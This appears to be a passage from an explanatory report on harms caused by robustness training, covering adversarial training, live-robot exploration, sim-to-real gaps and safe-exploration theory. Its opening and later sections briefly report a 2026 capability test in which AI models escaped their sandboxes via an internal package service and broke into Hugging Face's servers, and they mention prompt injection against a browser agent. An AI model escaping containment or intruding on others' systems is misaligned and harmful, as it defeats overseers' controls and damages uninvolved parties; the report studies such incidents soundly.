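# Harms caused by robustness training in live and physical environments

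## What robustness training is and how it can do harm

Robustness is how well a system keeps working under attacks, faults or conditions its designers did not plan for. Robustness training tries to improve it by exposing the system to attacks, faults or untried actions. Training in a live environment, where actions affect real equipment, people or services, can itself do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its AI models could exploit software flaws, with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

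### The three procedures

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs or disturbances chosen to make it fail. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network until its average error on a set of examples is small. Adversarial training swaps each example for the worst version of it that an attacker could produce within some limit, and reduces the error on those instead. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, write this as

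$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x_i\|<\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a training input (a camera image, say), $y_i$ the correct output, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the size of its error. The inner maximum is the attacker's move: find the most damaging altered input $\tilde{x}$ that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The outer minimum is the trainer's reply.

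A physical example is a mobile robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre, steering by laser scans. The attacks happen inside a computer before the robot moves, so any harm tends to show up late. An online example is the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which reads web pages and clicks and types for its user. Attackers can hijack such an agent by planting text in a page, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for such text. ITPro reported that the company then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that still succeed.

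A stress test puts a system under deliberate attack, fault or overload to see whether and how it fails. The people running the test learn from it, but the system need not. Driving a prototype automated car on public roads is a physical example, where the difficulties come from ordinary traffic. OpenAI's July test is an online example, in which its models had to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release.

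Exploration means trying actions whose results are not known, to learn from them. A legged robot explores when it tries a new way of placing its feet. A website explores when it shows some visitors an untried ranking of search results to find out whether they prefer it.

### Learning by trial and error

Exploration is central to reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error: actions that earn reward become more likely. At each step the learner observes its situation, picks an action by a rule called its policy, and receives a number, the reward. In the standard form, which As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, also use, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

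$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

which is the expected total of the rewards $r_t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Nobody hands the learner the right answers. It finds out whether an action is good by taking it, or by taking something similar, and some of the actions it has to try are bad ones. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, makes the point about legged robots, which are unstable to begin with and are likely to fall while they learn.

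*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch. An overhead camera tracked the robot, and the reward at each step was the distance it had moved in the intended direction. The team used two learning algorithms. One chose a random action about a quarter of the time. The other began with about four minutes of random movement, which the team had shortened from the default partly because random actions could damage the robot. With either algorithm, the robot was walking within about an hour.

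### Simulation and its gap from reality

Most skills take longer than that. Two-legged walking typically needs tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous operation, during which the robot would steadily wear, a serious failure would become more likely, and someone would have to stand by to reset the robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives this as the reason nearly all current work on robot locomotion starts in simulation. A simulator is a program that approximates what the real world would do next. It can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and without damaging any hardware when they fall.

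The trouble is the word "approximately". Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and "performance gap" for its effect on a given policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Aljalbout and colleagues list several ways simulators differ from the real world. Simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid and simplify friction. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones. Simulated people follow preset movements, and a policy can come to depend on that. A policy may also score well by exploiting the simulator's errors, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy to hardware can endanger the robot and anyone near it. The scoring itself can also be wrong. *Physical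 AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that earns credit for pushing a part in to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

The size of the gap depends on the task, but it appears even under favourable conditions. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies in a simulation of their own robot and tested a sample of them on the real robot. All of the sampled policies walked in the right direction, but the one that was best in simulation came sixth on the robot. In *Physical Atari* (2026), the experimenters let a robot learn for six hours and then moved the policy to another body of the same design. Performance fell even though no simulator was involved, then recovered somewhat as learning continued.

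This is why people go on to train or test on live systems. The usual compromise is to train in simulation first and then fine-tune on the real machine, but fine-tuning can make the policy worse. Many RL methods keep a running estimate, called a critic, of how much reward each action will eventually bring. A critic trained in simulation will overrate some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts towards those actions, which take the robot into situations where the critic's estimates are even less accurate, and the errors grow. In more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, As and colleagues found that common default settings could cause this, so that the robot lost what it had learned in simulation. Keeping the old data and updating the policy more slowly than the critic made learning stable.

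Live practice also rarely produces the disturbances that matter most for robustness. A robot may walk for weeks without meeting the one that will topple it. Someone therefore has to provoke these disturbances, and provoking a fault on real equipment is riskier than waiting for one.

The rough counterpart to a simulator for online systems is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Simulated events cannot physically hurt anyone, but a sandbox is a real computer on a real network, and one weak connection can let a program reach other systems. OpenAI had given its sandboxes access to an internal service for installing software packages, and the models escaped through that service.

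### Three kinds of harm

Training-time harm is damage that happens while the training or test is running. Repeated impacts wore down the Open Ant robot's feet, and one of its legs broke during a training run. The people who run the procedure usually bear this harm, through repair bills and lost hours, and they are also in a good position to prevent it. They can build a sturdier machine, stop the run, or install a safety filter, which replaces an action judged unsafe before the machine carries it out. Yang describes a similar safeguard, a recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot is about to fall. With it, a real four-legged robot learned two tasks without falling and a harder one, balancing on two legs, with four falls.

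Residual harm occurs after training, because the training left the system worse in some respect. Lechner and colleagues' robots became provably immune to the worst-case inputs they had trained on, but drove significantly worse in ordinary use. This is a loss of nominal performance, meaning performance with no attack or fault. It affects whoever uses the system afterwards, and they may not know how the developers trained it. A safety filter that runs only during training does not prevent residual harm. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which presents a method for reducing falls while a robot learns, states that the method changes how safely training reaches a policy but not what the finished policy can do. Addressing residual harm requires comparing the system before and after training, under ordinary conditions as well as under attack, and giving somebody the authority to keep the old version.

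Third-party harm falls on people or organizations that had no part in the training or test. Hugging Face is one example, and a cyclist struck by a prototype car would be another. They did not agree to the risk, cannot easily prepare for it, and may gain little from the result. Containment protects them, for example through a better sandbox or a smaller blast radius, which is the share of a system or its users that a test can affect. It also helps if the testers can quickly notice when something has escaped and have a plan for warning those affected.

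These categories overlap. Training-time and residual harm are defined by when the damage occurs, and third-party harm by who suffers it, so a test car that hits a cyclist does training-time harm to a third party. A safeguard against one kind of harm can also worsen another. Moving all training into a simulator removes the training-time harm, but it can increase the residual harm if the policy learns to rely on the simulator's mistakes.

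### What counts as a case

An event qualifies only if somebody ran a procedure to improve or measure robustness and that procedure caused the harm. Road testing counts as such a procedure because its purpose is to find out how a car copes with traffic that engineers did not script. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities also count, as stress tests, because they strain a model's restraints to find out what the model would do without them. A delivery robot's fall down a flight of stairs, however serious, does not qualify if it happens on a normal working day.

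Learning on a live machine fits the term "robustness training" less closely. Lupu and colleagues wanted a robot that walked, and robustness was not their stated goal. This report still includes such work because a main reason for learning on hardware is to make the controller cope with whatever the simulator left out. The same argument applies to training AI agents on live computer systems, but less certainly, because their developers mostly want general ability.

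It can be hard to tell whether a case meets the causal condition, even with a toy-sized robot. When one of the Open Ant's legs broke, the team noticed that a screw was missing, which may have put extra load on the part. Exploration probably contributed to the break, but careless assembly may have too. Another leg cracked because a person had overloaded it by hand, so that case clearly does not meet the condition.

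Official definitions are compatible with this approach. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident to include harm from developing a system, even before broad deployment. The definition requires actual harm, for example to health, property or critical infrastructure. Near misses are classed as hazards, so a robot that stumbles and catches itself is at most a hazard.

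### What the evidence can show, and why counts need a denominator

Theory can show what must follow from stated assumptions, for instance that making a controller safe in one region pushes its errors into another, but not whether those assumptions hold for a particular robot. Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate residual harm because they compare systems with and without the training, though they usually cover only a few machines in one laboratory. Records of real machines show actual wear and breakage, often with nothing to compare them against. An accident investigation can reconstruct in great detail how one test went wrong without establishing how often such tests do.

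AI laboratories often write the reports on their own incidents. OpenAI's account of July 2026 is unusual because it is so full and because two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases hold only what somebody has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, and that outsiders cannot analyse reports a developer keeps private. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that such databases generally reflect reporting behaviour more than how often harm occurs.

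Statistics could answer the question of frequency, but only with a denominator: harm per run, per hour or per mile. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes together at least three things, which one can write roughly as

$$\text{recorded incidents} \approx \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{share reported}$$

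A rising count of database entries may mean that a system has become more dangerous, but it may equally mean that more people use it or that journalists have taken an interest. Entries also differ in how many harms they represent. In one worked example, on chatbots and self-harm, the matching entries rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, but the estimated number of harms behind them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few entries stood for very many conversations. Three of the twelve entries described safety tests.

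Road testing offers a plainer example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, including prototypes. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) counted 130 crashes between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, of which 108 involved no reported injuries and one involved serious injuries. It is impossible to tell from the count whether this record is good or bad, because the companies did not have to report how many vehicles they ran or how far these drove. A company can report more crashes than a rival simply because it drives more. This information is still missing from data running to May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has asked the regulator to require standardized mileage reports.

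Rates of harm are no easier to estimate in a laboratory. Lupu and colleagues ran fifteen main training runs of 80 minutes each on their robots, 20 hours in all. One leg broke in that time, but a rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low. The worn feet and cracked housings date from earlier development work, so they can't be included in a rate for those 20 hours.

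## What theory says about the cost of learning in a live environment

If engineers knew the rates of harm, they could use arithmetic to decide whether to train on a live system. Let $n$ be the number of exposures during training, such as shoves, faults or untried actions, and $h$ the expected harm from each. Let $N$ be the amount of later use, $r_0$ the harm per unit of use without the training, and $r_1$ the harm per unit of use with it. The training pays only if

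$$n\,h < N\,(r_0 - r_1)$$

The left side is the training-time harm and the right side is the harm avoided later. $r_1$ covers residual harm and must include any loss of nominal performance. If training makes the system worse overall, $r_1$ exceeds $r_0$ and no amount of later use will offset the training-time harm.

### An invented example

A company owns a fleet of legged inspection robots. It plans to shove one robot 2,000 times so that its controller learns to recover, then copy the controller to the others. One shove in 100 breaks a leg, which costs $1,500 to repair, so the average cost per shove, $h$, is $15 and the training costs $30,000. The fleet will walk for 500,000 hours in total. An untrained robot has a damaging fall every 10,000 hours and a trained one every 25,000 hours. At $1,500 a fall, the hourly cost of falls is $0.15 without training ($r_0$) and $0.06 with it ($r_1$).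 The training therefore saves 500,000 × $0.09 = $45,000 in repairs, for a net gain of $15,000. If the fleet walked for less than about 333,000 hours, the company would lose money on the training.

The company can't know $r_1$ before it trains, and measuring it afterwards is slow. Suppose it runs the new controller for 50,000 hours and counts two falls, where the old controller would have had about five. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, which includes five, so the training may have achieved nothing. The company only breaks even at three falls per 50,000 hours, just one more than it counted.

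The formula also adds everyone's harm together. If a shoved robot falls on a factory worker, the worker's injury goes into the same sum as the company's savings, and the total can be favourable even though the worker was hurt for the company's gain. One remedy is to apply the inequality to each party separately. A passer-by who will never benefit from the robots has an $N$ of zero, so any expected harm to that person, however small, fails the test.

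Irreversible harm can also end a project before it saves any money. Suppose the company has a single prototype, and each shove has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking it and ending the project. The chance of completing 2,000 shoves is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 13.5%, so the expected saving drops from $45,000 to about $6,100. Repairs also cost less on average, because the project often ends early, but they still come to about $13,000, excluding the price of the prototype.

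Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this last problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent, either because somebody resets the system after each attempt or because the learner can always get back to where it was. The usual measure of success is regret, the gap between the reward the learner earned and the reward a better policy would have earned. An algorithm counts as good if its average regret per step shrinks to zero, even if it makes serious mistakes early on. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that such algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works. If mistakes can be permanent, an untried action could lead to a very good outcome or to disaster, and a learner that relies on trial alone cannot tell which before trying it.

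### Why an agent sure of becoming optimal risks ruin

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption that mistakes are reversible. Its agent is a reinforcement learner that is never reset and receives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent can't rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

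The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment $\nu$,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the discounted future reward the agent's policy will earn from that point, scaled so that maximum reward forever equals 1, and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the most any policy could earn from the same point. The standard is lenient because the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent stuck in a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the pit.

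The theorem requires one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven".

1. Take any behaviour that a program could specify, such as stepping towards a staircase, and any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the behaviour there five times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent tries the behaviour a sixth time. From then on, every reward is the maximum. This environment is odd but computable, so the agent has to become optimal in it too.
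3. The agent never makes the sixth attempt. Its experience is therefore the same in both environments, and so are its actions.
4. In the imagined environment, the best policy would make the sixth attempt and collect the maximum. The agent stays below the maximum by a lasting margin, because its rewards are those of the real environment, which has no heaven. It therefore fails to become optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent must repeat every such behaviour infinitely often.
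5. Now suppose that some behaviour destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, and that the opportunity for it keeps arising. The chance of surviving $k$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the chance is about 37% after 100 attempts and below 1% after 500.

The agent avoids destruction only if it stops having opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer take any destructive action has lost much of its ability to act. They prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

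The theorem shows that no exploration method, however clever, can be both safe and certain to find the best policy in every computable environment. It does not estimate the danger of a six-hour training run, because it concerns infinite time and no robotics team requires its controller to become optimal in every such environment.

An agent can avoid the result by giving up that certainty. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another action gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 afterwards. An agent that tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing then assigns a probability of 102/103 to the action never giving a reward. It values another attempt at no more than about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so it stops exploring. It may miss a real improvement, and whether its caution is warranted depends on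 how accurate its initial beliefs were.

### Exploring only where return is possible

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that most physical systems are not ergodic because they would break before they had explored much. They propose that the agent explore only in ways that leave it a way back to its starting state. A novice pilot of a model helicopter does something like this by flying low enough to land safely if the motor is switched off.

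In their definition, an exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a single return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr(\pi_r \text{ reaches home after a recall at time } T) \geq \delta$$

where the probability also covers the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The words "a single return policy" matter. Suppose the agent is certain that a way back exists, but thinks it equally likely to lie to the left or to the right, and a wrong turn is fatal. Every possible map contains a route home, yet setting out is unsafe because the agent wouldn't know which route to take.

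Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that meets this condition is $\delta$-safe, but some $\delta$-safe policies don't meet it.

The method was tested in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in craters. Ordinary exploration soon got it stuck in one, after reducing the uncertainty of the map by 3,214 units of entropy. Exploration with a 98% safety level, which still permits the loss of one rover in fifty, reduced it by 7,680 units, and exploration with a 70% level by 35,975. Some caution thus improved learning, because a stranded rover can no longer explore. But at a required safety level of 100%,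 the rover could not explore at all.

A later method, SafeMDP, explores outwards from states known to be safe while keeping a way back. According to *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), it gives similar guarantees with less computation in environments where each action has a fixed result.

Defining safety as the ability to return works well for a lone rover but less well around people. A test car that injures a cyclist can usually still drive back, so the rule would permit the collision unless the designers had included the cyclist's health in the state the system must be able to return to.

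### Putting a limit on harm

Designers can also measure harm directly and set a limit on it. In a constrained decision process, each step produces a reward and also a cost, which might count hard impacts. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study the version in which each attempt, or episode, lasts $H$ steps. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \leq b$$

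where $V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, and $b$ is the limit. The limit applies to an average. If $b$ is 10, a policy that costs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the other one complies.

Liu and colleagues work out how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, given $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. If the finished policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, which is no more than a learner with no limit would need. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, their algorithm needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where $\zeta$ is how far below the limit the safest possible policy stays. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many episodes. With 100 steps per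 episode, that is roughly 400 times as many when $\zeta$ is 5 and 10,000 times as many when $\zeta$ is 1.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove much of this difference, because *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a matching lower bound even for a learner with the advantage of sampling any state and action at will. In the break-even formula, a strict requirement on the finished policy reduces residual harm but raises $n$, the number of exposures in training.

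The strict standard also does not cover individual training episodes. While the algorithm is learning, Liu and colleagues bound only the net total by which episodes exceed the limit, so a cautious episode can offset a harmful one. To stay within the limit from the start, a learner needs prior knowledge. The method in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) does so with high probability if it begins with a policy that is strictly within the limit and whose cost is known. Without such a policy, it can only keep the total violation bounded. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) explains that without a known safe starting point, even the learner's first action may be unsafe. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that the known policy protects the early episodes, when the learner is most uncertain about costs.

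A safe policy leaves room for exploration when its expected harm is below the permitted limit, and this gap is called the slack. Suppose the limit is 10 units of expected harm per episode, the safe policy causes 4, and no episode can cause more than 100. A learner that tries something new in a random fraction $p$ of episodes causes an expected harm of at most $4(1-p) + 100p$ per episode. This stays within the limit as long as $p$ is no more than 6/96, or one episode in 16. The calculation requires a known ceiling on the harm an episode can cause. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that methods with a safe fallback generally depend on this ceiling and on knowing the slack. Even when both are known, an exploratory episode may still cause the full 100 units of harm.

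### Exploring on a budget

An online service usually has a version that already works, and its owner knows roughly what that version earns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new landing pages but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward of that option only. If $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the current page and $\mu_{I_s}$ that of the page shown to visitor $s$, the requirement is

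$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \geq (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated loss, here 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the exploration budget, and it must never become negative.

Suppose the current page earns 0.5 per visitor, and the company must average at least 0.45. Each visitor who sees the current page adds 0.05 to the company's surplus over that minimum. A new page might earn nothing, so showing it once could use up 0.45 of the surplus. Nine visitors therefore have to see the current page before the tenth can see a new one.

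If the new page really earns 0.4, the trial has used only 0.05 of the budget, and if it earns 0.6, the trial has added 0.15. The company doesn't yet know what the page earns, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates the budget from a cautious estimate for each page that is very likely to be below the true average. At first the estimate is close to zero, and about one visitor in ten sees something new. The estimate rises as data come in, and once it passes 0.45, the new page no longer uses up the budget.

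The constraint adds regret of the order of $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $K$ is the number of new options and $L$ grows only logarithmically with time. For four new pages, $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 80, and it rises to 800 if the company will tolerate only a 1% loss. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid extra regret of the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$. Still, the regret from learning grows faster over time, so the constraint accounts for a shrinking share of the total. In their simulations with a 10% tolerance, the average regret eventually came close to that of the unconstrained algorithm. A simpler plan, in which the company saves up the whole budget before exploring, does much worse because it multiplies the regret, while Conservative UCB only adds to it.

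This guarantee protects the company's total. A visitor who receives a harmful page gets nothing back from the nine who saw the usual one.

The guarantee also becomes weaker when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to reinforcement learning and finds that no learner can be guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline on every run. Returning to the baseline policy also may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, a robot lying on its side earns no reward by resuming its old gait.

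### Asking a mentor for help

A learner with no safe policy of its own may be able to ask someone who has one. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, an agent faces a new situation in each of $T$ rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The probability of avoiding it altogether is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

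$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{mentor}} - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{agent}}$$

Multiplying makes small risks count. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

Their first result is that if the agent asks the mentor for help in only a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes it. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks too few questions has to guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong a fixed fraction of the time. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough rounds these risks add up to near-certain catastrophe.

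The agent can do better under two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Second, the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. Under this condition, called local generalization, using the mentor's action from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ raises the risk by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$, a constant times the distance between them.

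The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted the mentor's answers correctly, so its mistakes are rare. Before acting on a candidate's suggestion, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor, which keeps each mistake small.

Under these assumptions, the regret falls towards zero roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of questions put to the mentor grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, a million rounds would take about 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. A robot's joints and sensors can supply more than ten dimensions, so the mentor would have to answer questions in most rounds.

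The paper did not settle whether such an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible moves and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can, under similar assumptions, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of dimensions. For a million rounds, this gives about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. They say that for large $n$ this is only barely better than asking every time, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

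Cohen and colleagues had earlier built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. They then tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where about a fifth of the cells were permanent traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee asked for help in about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents designed to become optimal in any environment, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

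Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor and can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining is always harmless, but the agent learns nothing from it. They show that if sufficiently extreme situations are common enough, trying the policy even once without checking how unfamiliar the situation is can make the expected loss infinite. Their algorithm therefore uses the policy only within a trusted region around familiar situations. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can learn safely and the agent should always abstain.

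### Assumptions that fail on real machines

Abstaining and falling back on a safe policy both require a safe option to be available at all times. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* describes a "do-nothing" policy as common in applications. A website can keep its current page, and a slow robot arm can often stop. A car in motorway traffic, an aircraft in flight and a two-legged robot in mid-stride have no such policy, because stopping is dangerous.

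Local generalization is doubtful wherever a machine touches something. A robot's foot holds if it lands a centimetre inside the edge of a step but slips off if it lands a centimetre outside. Plaut and colleagues answer that a suitable description of the situation would place two such cases far apart. The agent then needs a reliable way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly remains a major open problem.

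Their theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state. A missing screw, like the one in the Open Ant's leg, is part of a robot's state, but few robots have a sensor for it. Robots also change during training, as the Open Ant did when its feet wore down. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* allows for safety limits that change slowly, which might cover gradual wear on a foot but would not cover a leg that snaps.

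A mentor also has to answer in time. In the models, the environment doesn't change while the agent waits for an answer, but a person can't advise a robot that is already toppling. An automatic safeguard can react fast enough, as Yang's recovery policy did for a four-legged robot, but its designers have to work out beforehand which states lead to a fall and how the robot can still prevent it.

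## Experiments on adversarially trained robot controllers

Adversarial training usually runs inside a computer, so nearly all of its harm is residual. The left side of the break-even inequality is then close to zero, and the training is worthwhile if it makes the robot fail less often in use.

### One step of adversarial training

The min-max formula from the first section is easier to work with when the attack has its own symbol, $\mu_i$:

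$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\mu_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\mu_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The other symbols keep their meanings. The attacker adds the change $\mu_i$ to the image $x_i$, and the trainer adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce its error on the changed image. $\|\mu_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change.

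Finding the worst change exactly would take far too long for a network of realistic size, so trainers approximate it. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) describes a quick approximation called the fast gradient sign method. One training step with this method works as follows.

1. The trainer draws a small batch of images, perhaps 64, with their correct outputs.
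2. For every pixel, the computer calculates whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the network's error.
3. It moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the error, so that $\mu_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_i)$. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, with $\varepsilon = 2$, a pixel at 120 becomes 118 or 122.
4. The network processes the altered images, and the computer calculates how each number in $\theta$ affects the error on them.
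5. It shifts $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers this error.

The next batch needs fresh attacks because the network has changed. A slower, stronger version splits the attack into several smaller moves and recalculates the direction before each one. People can barely see changes of up to 8 brightness steps.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple statistical example to show how adversarial training can reduce nominal performance. A classifier predicts a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Its inputs are one strong feature, which equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

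Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. A single weak feature points to the right label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to $-0.03$ (for a label of $+1$), which makes their average wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but this robustness reduces ordinary accuracy by almost 5 points.

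Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this trade-off on such data. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier must rely on the weak features whenever the strong one is misleading. An attacked input looks the same as these cases, so the classifier relies on the weak features there too and gets the answer wrong.

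More training data would not remove this conflict. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it when they were plentiful. The example does not establish how much accuracy a robot would lose, which depends on the features its task needs.

### A robot that follows its operator

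Lechner and colleagues measured the loss on a real robot in 2021. They first generalized adversarial training so that designers could also impose safety rules:

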